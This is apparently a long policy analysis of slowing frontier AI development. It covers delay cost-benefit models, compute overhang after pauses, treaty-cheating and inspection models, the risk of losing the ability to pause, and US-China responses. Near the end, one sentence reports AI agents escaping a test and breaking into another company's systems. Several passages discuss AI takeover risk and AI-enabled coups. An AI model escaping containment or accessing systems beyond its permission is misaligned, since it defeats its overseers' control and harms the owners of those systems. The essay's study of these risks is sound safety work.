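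Other assumptions change the answer about as much. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay in Bostrom's basic model is eight months. If people care 3% less about each later year of life, it rises to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, it falls to zero. If people are moderately averse to gambling with their lives as well, it rises again to about a year. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own.

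### Growth against survival

Lives aren't the only thing a delay costs. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster economic growth. In his simplest model, a year of AI-driven growth is worth having as long as

δ < g / v

where δ is the risk of extinction that year, g is the growth and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American policymakers value a year of life at about $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. With growth of 10%, the most extinction risk worth accepting is about 1.7% a year.

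Small differences around that line have large effects. Under one common assumption about how people value money, a yearly extinction risk of 1% makes it best to run AI for 40 years, which would raise consumption 55-fold with a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a yearly risk of 2%, it's best to stop at once. If extra money loses its value somewhat faster as people get richer, the best period at 1% is only 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%.

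Delaying AI gives up less than forgoing its growth entirely. If AI would raise growth to 10%, and the economy would grow by about 2% without it, a year's delay gives up about 8%. Dividing by 6 gives the cut in risk that would make up for this loss, about 1.3 percentage points. This is an upper bound, because richer people would miss the 8% less. Adding the 0.73 points for deaths raises the threshold to about 2 points, assuming the AI ended all deaths and raised growth to 10% as soon as it arrived. The threshold would be much lower for an AI with slower effects.

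Jones's second model covers a single choice between adopting AI and never using it. The table gives the highest one-time extinction risk that would be worth accepting.

| How fast extra money loses its value | Growth of 10% | Unlimited wealth | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

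Jones considers the lower two rows more realistic. In those rows, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because there is a limit to how much a person can enjoy it. Longer lives justify a far larger risk, because years of life are also what extinction would take away. So the strongest argument against delay is medical, and it weakens quickly if AI turns out to be better at making people rich than at keeping them alive.

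Jones notes that these models leave out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the work to include pauses for safety research. A 2025 correction showed that some pause is best in certain cases.

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) compares the risk from AI with that from Covid-19. During the pandemic, the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP to fight a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and Jones notes that many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. At the usual $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of the cases Jones modelled, the risk from AI justified spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even without counting future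 generations.

At the same price, avoiding a 1% risk of death for some 340 million Americans is worth about $34 trillion. The immediate $20 trillion stock market loss that McCluskey estimates would therefore be worth accepting in exchange for a cut in risk of about 0.6 percentage points. Adding this loss to the cost of slower growth would count some of the same harm twice, because share prices already reflect much of that growth. The fall in share prices also measures what shareholders lose, which may overstate the loss to society as a whole.

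### Counting people who don't exist yet

All these thresholds count only people alive today. A catastrophe would also prevent future generations from existing, whereas a one-year delay would at most make them wait a year for the benefits. The cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay falls from 0.73 percentage points to about 0.04 if the next thousand years of births, at the current 130 million a year, count as much as people now alive. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

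Something else, such as nuclear war, could destroy humanity during a delay. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk from AI with these background risks, assuming that a safe superintelligence would remove them. If the background risks add up to 0.1% a year, a one-year delay has to cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile, however many future people are counted.

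Future generations would lose more from a permanent ban than from a temporary delay. In Jones's model, giving them more weight makes people less willing to gamble on AI that only brings wealth. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. That holds only if the alternative is never having AI. If AI instead arrives a few years later, those generations still get their longer lives, so concern for them favours a temporary delay and makes Barnett's worry more serious.

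Bostrom's decision to leave future people out drew sharp criticism. In his earlier essay *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that most people care about what comes after them and would never accept a large chance of extinction in return for a very long life. Commenters on Bostrom's online version argued that his starting point determined his conclusion. One asked how politicians would react if everyone became infertile but lived happily to the end. They would surely call it a catastrophe, although nobody alive would die any sooner. Bostrom replied that governments still spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future, and that it's useful to work out what different moral views imply.

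Governments can justify more caution than they show now without counting future generations. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, applied to people alive today, supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. An argument based on all future people goes too far because it would require extreme sacrifices from the present generation that no democracy would accept.

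Who decides may matter more than the formula. Binder finds that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept larger gambles than would be best for humanity. An executive who hopes AI will extend their life might launch a system that most people would rather delay. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, but no company or government has proposed asking them.

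## What happens when a slowdown ends

A one-year pause may delay advanced AI by less than a year. If chips and methods pile up during the pause, companies can use them all at once when it ends and make up some of the lost progress within months. AI policy researchers call these unused chips and methods an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* measures it by how quickly leading companies could make their systems more capable if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. A sudden rise in capability is bad for safety because it gives researchers and governments less time to respond just when models are becoming dangerous.

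### Stored-up chips and stored-up methods

Chips build up when a rule stops companies from training bigger models but lets factories keep making chips. Companies can use the extra chips to serve customers until the rule ends, then immediately move them to training. Training methods also build up if researchers keep finding better ones but aren't allowed to use them on a frontier model.

A shortage of capital leaves far fewer unused chips and methods than a deliberate pause does. If lenders refuse to fund a data centre, nobody buys the chips for it. Researchers still improve their methods, but no rule stops them from using each improvement straight away on the chips they have, so most of the gain goes into better models during the shortage. The main exceptions are methods that only work in larger training runs than their company can afford.

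### What two years can store up

Suppose a training run would occupy a company's whole fleet of chips for 100 days. Two years later, a run that produces an equally capable model takes

days = 100 / (C × A)

where C is how many times the fleet has grown and A is how many times more efficient the methods have become.

| What happens for two years | C | A | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pause: chips double yearly, methods stand still | 4 | 1 | 25 |
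| Training pause: chips double yearly, methods improve threefold a year | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Capital shortage: chips stand still, methods improve threefold a year | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Capital shortage: chips stand still, methods slow down for lack of experiments | 1 | 3.1 | 32 |
| Pause with a research ban: chips double yearly | 4 | 1.25 | 20 |
| Pause with a research ban and no new chips | 1 | 1.25 | 80 |

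The 25-day case assumes that research stops completely, which is unlikely under a rule that limits only training runs. Such a rule would lead to something closer to three days. With the newer estimate of sixfold yearly gains from methods, that figure would be 17 hours.

The 11-day case assumes researchers can keep up their pace without extra chips. If research is limited only by compute for experiments, as in the model Whitfill and colleagues fitted to OpenAI, methods improve about 3.1-fold in two years instead of ninefold, and the run takes 32 days. Both cases assume companies replace chips as they wear out.

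Governments can keep both kinds of overhang small, but doing so has drawbacks. The last two rows show the effect of a research ban like the one Scher and colleagues propose, assuming methods improve at a tenth of the usual pace. Even with the ban, the run would take a fifth as long if chip production continued.

In practice, no company could train a frontier model in three days, because many of the steps have to happen in sequence. The company would more likely train for about 100 days again, with 36 times the effective compute of the old run. Without a pause, it would have reached that point after two years. A full catch-up therefore takes AI no further than it would have gone, but it compresses two years of progress into a few months.

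### How much of the delay survives

That is the worst case, and in the best case companies resume at their old pace and stay two years behind. AI Impacts expects something in between, partly because developers learn from each training run. A run of 10^28 operations goes better if the company did one of 10^27 a year earlier. A paused company also misses the revenue, investment and recruits that a better model would have brought.

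The essay *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, written in August 2023, argues that a pause lowers demand for everything that advances AI. Chipmakers would expand less, investors would fund less research and fewer people would enter the field. The jump after a pause would leave safety researchers less time with advanced models only if companies used up the overhang within months, when without a pause they would have taken perhaps two years to pass through the last stages. The essay considers such a fast catch-up unlikely.

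A commenter disagreed and multiplied the gains that would build up over a three-year pause. Better chips would give 64 times as much compute per dollar, better methods another factor of 64, and growing budgets a factor of 8, for a combined factor of about 32,000. The essay's author replied that neither chipmakers nor AI companies would keep investing as if there were no pause.

The commenter is probably closer to the truth about chips in a short pause. Companies that stop training can still use their chips to serve customers, so chip factories have a reason to keep producing. A five-year restriction could be different. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* points out that chipmakers improve their technology by producing at scale, so years of weaker demand would slow the growth of the overhang.

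*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, models how much delay might remain after a pause ends. In the model, AI at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating coding to outperforming top human experts in every field. Compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress. A company that pauses for the first 12 months therefore resumes at twice its old speed and, by the paper's formula, finishes only about five months late. If it starts the same pause in month 12 instead, it finishes about nine months late, because less work remains to be done at the faster speed.

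In this model, catching up can reduce risk. The scenario starts with a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. Even if nobody learns anything about safety during the early pause, that chance falls by almost five percentage points, because the company later spends less time at each dangerous level of capability. But Gan assumes that moving twice as fast is only twice as risky. If haste makes developers careless, catching up could add more risk than it removes.

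### A faster intelligence explosion

*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* argues that stored-up chips hardly matter, because AI replacing human researchers will speed up progress far more. But those AI researchers would run on the same chips, so a larger stock of chips would also increase that speed-up.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) estimates how fast an intelligence explosion could be if a slowdown collapsed. It criticises *AI 2040* (2026), a detailed scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the scenario, software progress pauses from about 2030, but the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. On that estimate, an explosion that would have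 lasted a year would last two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

Banned algorithms would accumulate too. Under the plan, companies may study new algorithms but must publish them, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could start using all the banned algorithms almost immediately.

To deter this, each country would keep its data centres where the other could destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out such an attack, because it would lose its own data centres in return. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop the cheating country from rebuilding.

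Whether the plan is still worth it depends on how dangerous AI would be without it. If an intelligence explosion were 99% likely to kill everyone anyway, making it 100 times faster could hardly make things worse. If the risk were 10% and a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, the stockpiled chips could do great harm.

Forethought leans towards stopping the growth of compute and letting capabilities rise slowly through better methods. If that went badly, governments could add chips later, whereas few would agree to destroy data centres they already had. The serious drawbacks are that methods leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and that systems that gain ability through new methods may reason in ways people can't read.

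### Why a pause gets harder to keep

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out how growing compute could undermine an agreement before its planned end. In its example, two countries stop improving their models when one is six months behind. If the lagging country secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to overtake the other's frozen model. Because compute keeps growing, it could close the same gap faster if it started cheating later, leaving the leader less time to notice and respond.

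Gan assigns each outcome an invented value, the same for both countries. Pausing together is worth 2.5, cheating without detection 3.2, and racing 1.0. Inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, so the chance that they miss it for w months is e^(−mw). If they find it in time, the other country restarts and both are back in the race. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

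1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5

This holds if m is at least 0.383 / w, where w is the number of months a cheating country needs to overtake the other. Inspections reduce each country's payoff by 27 × m, and neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing, so m can't exceed 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only while w is at least 6.9. In the example, w falls below 6.9 after 18.9 months.

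| Months into the pause | Months a cheat needs to overtake | Discoveries needed per month | Value of pausing after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At 24 months, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for inspections. Inspections at the minimum rate catch only 32% of cheats in time, which is enough to deter cheating because a country that cheats risks losing so much.

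The date cooperation ends depends heavily on the assumptions. Halving the cost of inspections extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, or if the leader needs two months to restart, cooperation lasts until month 10.9. If both countries must do the same amount of safety research, pausing becomes more valuable, and the agreement can last until month 25.5.

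Gan also considers the catastrophe scenario, where the risks are much higher. At first a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating, so its threat to restart isn't credible. The threat becomes credible after about six months of safety research, and cooperation is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

The biggest weakness is the assumption that a country loses its position as soon as its rival passes the frozen model. In the model Gan uses, the leader still reaches the final milestone first even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full three years. A government that cares only about who finishes first would therefore have little reason to cheat. The 18.9-month figure doesn't predict how long a treaty would last, but Gan's reason for why the time needed to overtake falls is sound. That time would stop falling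 if chip production stopped, and it would fall even faster than Gan calculates if researchers kept finding new methods during the pause.

### Losing the ability to stop again

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains why governments that end a pause may not be able to stop AI development again if necessary. He lists 15 developments that would make AI harder to restrain. Four seem reversible, such as a refusal to accept foreign inspectors, and six would be difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to places nobody tracks. The other five are almost impossible to undo, including better training methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, even if its developer never releases it.

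A model developed after a pause ends might need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and its files would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Developers make many copies during training, and nobody knows how to prove to another country that all of them have been deleted. A government that allowed training to resume for too long could therefore never return to the situation it had during the pause.

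Better methods have a similar effect more gradually, as with the falling ceiling on training runs. Barnett cites estimates that efficiency improves between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. If a dangerous model needed 10,000 chips today, it would need only 100 after about four years at the lowest rate, or just over one year at the highest.

Nobody knows where these points of no return are, and governments may notice one only after passing it. Peter Barnett therefore wants them to take some fairly cheap steps now to keep a pause possible, before they decide whether to slow AI at all. They could require new chips to report their location, keep chip production concentrated in a few countries, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips.

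### When a delay does the most good

Like Bostrom's model, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* favours a late delay, during a "critical window" shortly before AI becomes dangerous. A six-month pause that ends before the window opens only moves the window six months later. If companies are still catching up when they reach it, they pass through it faster than they would have without the pause. The 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire* supports Amodei's point about weak models by noting that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, safety researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and mostly did theoretical work.

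Lifland and colleagues also want most of the extra time to come late in an intelligence explosion. A fixed limit on research compute adds most of it too early, while capabilities are still low. Their rule that companies may use only older models for AI research works better because it slows progress more when capabilities are higher. Davidson tentatively prefers an international pause in two years to one now, but he worries that arguing about the date could make any pause less likely.

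A pause can also come too late, because the models a company already has may be dangerous to keep running. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, pausing for a month at the start of the 18-month scenario reduces risk, but pausing for a month after about month 16 increases it. If safety research is equally productive throughout and its results stay useful, a 12-month pause works best at the very beginning, where it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%.

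Gan also considers a case that favours waiting, in which safety research triples in productivity as models improve and half of the early findings become outdated. The best pause then starts in month 9 and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for pausing immediately. That three-point difference is much smaller than the 45 points added by not pausing at all.

These results conflict less with the case for a late pause than they seem to. Gan's scenario begins after AI has automated coding, so even its earliest pause comes long after 2023. The case for waiting also assumes that people can tell when the critical window opens. According to the essay on critical windows, a full pause may be right if there are no warning signs or if harm could arrive suddenly.

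### Restarting in stages

AI Impacts advises governments to decide how a limit will end before they introduce it. A limit can disappear suddenly because it expires, a court strikes it down, or a new government fears that a rival is ahead. If the limit is a ceiling that rises every year, less held-back development is released at once when it ends. The AI Futures Project plans a negotiated restart because, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, a permanent pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and the race would then resume, perhaps in worse political conditions.

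In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan describes a controlled restart called "learn, then replay". A company puts all its compute into safety research for 12 months, then follows the development path it would have taken without the pause, at the original pace. By then its compute has quadrupled, so capability research needs only 12.5% of it instead of 50%. Every milestone arrives exactly 12 months late, whereas an uncontrolled restart would lose more than half of the delay by the end.

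The company can use the spare compute for safety research or for customers. If all of it goes to safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 2%, but customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If most of it goes to customers after the first year, they lose 4.7% of that value and the chance of catastrophe is 9%. The exact risks depend on guesses about how productive safety research is.

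A staged restart can take a very long time. In the two-year example, companies end the pause with 36 times the effective compute of the old run. If the government then raises the ceiling sixfold a year, the rate of growth before the pause, and chips and methods keep improving at the same rate, companies will always be able to use 36 times as much effective compute as the law allows. The ceiling would have to rise 36-fold a year to close the gap in two years, or about 15-fold a year to close it in four. Unless chip production or research slowed down, governments would have to choose between faster progress than before the pause and a permanent limit. Until the gap closed, companies and countries would still be tempted to cheat.

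### When the market recovers

Funding for AI can recover as suddenly as a government can lift a ban. AI Impacts notes that a rapid increase in funding, or a fall in the price of compute, could also let companies scale up quickly. But after two years of scarce capital, companies would have few unused chips, and their models would already include most of the better methods. Data centres and memory factories take years to build, so new investment would only slowly increase the compute available for training.

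If the company in the two-year example has missed two doublings of its fleet and catches up over the next two years, its fleet has to grow fourfold a year instead of twofold. With methods improving threefold a year, effective compute then grows 12-fold a year instead of sixfold, which is about 39% faster on a log scale. Methods that need large runs would add to this speedup. The acceleration would be clear, but much smaller than the jump after a training pause that lets chips and methods accumulate.

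AI development could restart faster if demand collapsed after companies had already built the data centres. Idle chips would be ready for use, as unused fibre was after the telecom crash, though the chips would lose their value within a few years. Widespread bankruptcies could also spread chips among many small buyers, making them harder to track if governments later wanted a pause.

Nobody would control the pace of such a recovery. Investors would not wait for safety tests, and investment might return just as AI became able to do most AI research. Gan's clock would not apply, because there would be no agreement to break, but there would also be no cap to raise in steps. A government that wanted a gradual recovery would need to set a cap before the recovery began. A cap on research compute set a little above what companies used during the slump would have almost no effect on them at first,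 but would start to limit them as they expanded.

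## Who is slowed and who gains ground

When capital becomes expensive, AI companies with little cash of their own slow down first. A legal limit on frontier research mainly holds back the companies already in front. Even if a funding shortage and a deliberate limit delayed AI equally, they could therefore leave different companies, and perhaps different countries, ahead.

### Who runs short of money first

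Neoclouds came under pressure first in 2026 because their borrowing is so high relative to their revenue. Nscale filed in September to sell shares at a valuation of $35 billion. Weber and colleagues point out that this valuation depends on contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic, and that Nscale has promised far more capacity than it has switched on.

Start-ups that train their own models come next, since most of them need new investors every year or two. Several stopped competing in 2024, when the Fed's rate was still above 5%. Inflection AI had raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, but in March 2024 Microsoft hired most of its staff and paid about $650 million, mainly for the right to use its models. By August, Amazon had hired the founders of Adept, and Google had hired those of Character.AI. High rates were probably only part of the reason, because the cost of training a competitive model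 was also rising fast.

Anthropic also needs outside money but gets it on much better terms. It planned to raise $100 billion by selling shares at a valuation of around $2 trillion, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). By mid-October, some investors were discussing a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Raising the same amount would then require selling about 6.7% of the company instead of 5%, which would be unwelcome but would give Anthropic little reason to stop training.

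Anthropic's suppliers are a bigger weakness. Anthropic has agreed to buy $45 billion of computing from Nscale and $35 billion from Lambda, another neocloud. If lenders stopped financing them, Anthropic would have to rely more on Amazon, to which it has already committed more than $100 billion over ten years. Amazon owns part of Anthropic and also sells its own AI models. Tight credit could make a frontier developer more dependent on a hyperscaler long before it stopped the developer's research.

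Hyperscalers can keep investing from their profits, and a state-funded programme can continue even if it never earns a return. Higher yields add to a government's interest bill, but the decision to keep funding its AI programme is mostly political.

### Would fewer developers race less?

If the weaker developers closed, the survivors could hire their researchers and take over their chips. Some people would welcome this, because fewer developers would mean fewer chances of a fatal mistake. If each of six developers independently had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%. With three developers, it would be about 14%. Fewer companies would also find it easier to agree on limits and check on one another.

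Competition also affects how careful each developer is. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in 2013 as a race in which a team can skip safety precautions to get ahead. Adding teams can make the race more dangerous, because a careful team is then more likely to lose.

But three evenly matched companies might race as hard as six, and each would have more chips than before. Each company's risk could then rise well above 5%. A funding squeeze reduces the pressure to race only if it leaves one developer so far ahead that it can wait without being overtaken, and such a developer would be very powerful.

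Tom Davidson and two colleagues explained the danger of that power in a 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and employees, any of whom might refuse. AI systems could replace many of those people. If several developers are at the frontier, a company or government that misused its AI would at least face others with systems about as strong.

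Which danger is greater depends on whether one is more afraid of an accident or of a deliberate takeover by people. The 2026 squeeze hurt neoclouds far more than frontier developers, so for now both arguments are about a deeper slump.

### Whether limits protect the leaders

Critics of Amodei's plan say the companies that asked for a slowdown would gain from it. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that the leaders want to "convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, called the proposal regulatory capture, meaning that an industry obtains rules that protect it from competitors. Global Times also notes that Amodei published his essay the day after news broke of Anthropic's planned share sale.

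The charge is most convincing for audits, because their cost doesn't shrink in proportion to the company. Anthropic's evaluation work with Accenture should cost it at least $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. The same sum would be 40% of the revenue of a start-up that took in $500 million a year.

Lawmakers can exempt smaller companies from a slowdown. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies its strictest duties only to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with over 10^26 operations. If a slowdown used a similar threshold, a start-up below it could keep working at full speed and gain on the leaders.

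But a compute threshold gets less reliable as training becomes more efficient. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. California's law can still cover a developer that has trained just one larger model, but a rule applied to each model separately would miss the smaller ones. Revenue or total R&D compute would identify the leaders better. A start-up close to the threshold might still choose to sell itself to a larger company rather than cross it.

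A limit on the share of compute that companies may spend on research, like the one Larsen and Dean propose, favors leaders more than a cap on the amount. Suppose a leader has ten times as much compute as a follower and equally good researchers. Under Greenblatt's formula, the leader finds new methods about 2.8 times (10^0.45) as fast. If both companies may spend only 20% of their compute on research, the leader keeps that advantage. If the law instead caps research compute at the follower's level, the advantage disappears.

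Sacks wants the companies to slow down on their own and ask for nothing in return. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he prefers product liability to an approval regime. New EU rules that take effect on 9 December 2026 move in that direction by imposing strict liability, under which a company pays for harm from a defective product even if it wasn't careless. With liability, no regulator has to decide who may train a model. But no start-up could pay for a catastrophe, and even a hyperscaler couldn't pay for the worst ones, so the threat of a lawsuit wouldn't deter them enough.

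Selfish motives don't make a proposal wrong, and they don't explain a strict proposal very well. McCluskey estimates that a two-year pause would immediately cut the value of frontier AI companies by 69%, which a company about to sell shares has little reason to want. Such a company might well want light rules that reassure investors, so the charge of regulatory capture fits resident evaluators and safety standards much better than it fits a halt.

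### If the United States slows down alone

President Trump's main objection is that China would catch up. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Associated Press's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson also ruled out a moratorium for the same reason. John Strand, who owns a computer security company, told TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will too.

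In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the United States led China in AI by about four to eight months. The Associated Press notes that Chinese models are just as capable as American ones by some measures, and often cheaper. Such measures can overstate the ability of a model trained on a rival model's answers, since it may do well on familiar tasks and worse on new ones.

The AI Futures Project's reply centers on this kind of copying, called distillation. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and use methods that American researchers discovered. If American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese developers would have less to copy. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would then take about a year to catch up, longer than the present gap.

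According to the *Financial Times*, as cited by Weber and colleagues, 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue came from rival developers using distillation to copy its models. On third-quarter revenue of nearly $17 billion, that would be roughly $1 billion in three months, though not necessarily all from China.

The AI Futures Project's figures also give a rough idea of how much the United States could slow down without losing its lead. If Chinese companies need twelve months to cover ground that American companies covered in six, they move at half the American pace, so they gain ground only if the American companies slow down by more than half.

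| American lead today | Chinese pace during a US halt, compared with the old US pace | US slowdown at which the lead starts to shrink |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 33% | 67% |
| 6 months | 50% | 50% |
| 8 months | 67% | 33% |

Limiting capabilities research to 20% of compute, as in Larsen and Dean's example, would slow progress by 28% to 44%. The lead over China would hold in every row if the slowdown were 28%, and would shrink only in the last row if it were 44%. Even then, China would need about six years to catch up.

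These results are probably too optimistic about the American lead. If new American models kept appearing for Chinese companies to copy, those companies would move faster than they could during a halt. A limit on research would also give them more model output to copy, because it moves chips from research to serving customers. Unless American companies got better at blocking distillation, Chinese developers could follow more closely, though distillation alone wouldn't take them past the models they copied. If Chinese AI systems began to do much of the research, the estimates in the table would no longer apply.

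Lifland and colleagues' second argument is that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined government, so if they race to build a superhuman AI, China could steal it soon after. If companies slowed down and spent the time on security, the United States might end up with a larger lead at the level of capability that matters most. The government could also drop the limit if Chinese dominance became imminent.

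They accept that the US would gain at most a year or so by acting alone, while an agreement with China could add years or even decades. In an example with admittedly rough numbers, a well-run US regime cuts the risk of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while the US stays ahead. Anyone who finds a 40% risk unacceptable would need China's cooperation to reduce it further.

### How China responded

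Two days after Amodei's essay, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Guo called instead for "open and inclusive development".

Chinese researchers objected most to Amodei asking China to help slow AI worldwide while also asking Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and to keep the American lead. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst, called the proposal groundless and hostile. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

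Open-weight models are a large part of China's AI industry. According to Global Times, Hugging Face's spring 2026 report found that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the platform, ahead of the American share. Developers can't take back model files they have already published, so a later agreement could restrict only new releases.

Beijing does worry about AI. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that, on the same weekend as Amodei's essay, the minister of state security listed six main risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime. The government also updated its AI risk framework. But Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies.

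By December the objections had become more general. Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, said at a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount." Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, reports that Gao wanted regulation to make AI trustworthy without holding it back. An adviser's opinion isn't government policy, and no American official had offered China a symmetrical deal. Still, nothing in these responses suggests that China would slow down just because the United States did.

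### What Trump and Xi agreed

President Trump and President Xi discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue about it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) notes that the two presidents signed nothing on guardrails.

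At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents but made no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Chinese systems, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face's, a quick explanation through the channel might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) reports that Xi wanted to continue the dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of AI.

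They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to set up "minimum guardrails".

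US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions human control of AI but no such military agreement.

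None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. A rule about military decisions applies to the use of finished systems, and an incident channel is used after something has gone wrong. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

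### Do US interest rates slow Chinese developers?

A rise in US interest rates has little direct effect on most Chinese developers. China restricts the flow of money across its borders, so its central bank can keep rates far below American ones. Throughout 2025, China's ten-year government bonds yielded less than 2%, under half the American yield. Alibaba, one of the country's largest AI investors, pays for much of its computing from its own profits, and a Chinese hedge fund created and financed DeepSeek. Since January 2025, the US government has barred Americans from investing in some Chinese AI developers, so those developers have less American funding to lose.

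Some Chinese AI companies raise money in Hong Kong, where the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares in January 2026. Hong Kong pegs its currency to the US dollar, so its interest rates tend to follow US rates. A fall in American AI stocks could also make investors there more cautious.

Cheaper capital helps Chinese developers only a little. By the annuity formula, chips financed at 4% instead of 6% can earn only about 5% less a year and still cover their cost. If export controls force a company to use chips that do half as much work for the same price, it must spend twice as much on chips for the same work. Bessent says the most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy is the H200, and that Chinese companies have ordered few of them while they try to develop their own. He thinks they are "probably many years behind" in chips.

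A long funding shortage confined to the United States would therefore let China gain ground, though more slowly than if Chinese developers had all the chips they could pay for. The AI Futures Project's point about copying also applies, because Chinese companies would have fewer new American models to learn from. But struggling data-centre owners outside the United States might rent idle chips to Chinese customers at low prices. The Commerce Department's new restrictions would make that harder if it can enforce them.

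### Safety work when money is short

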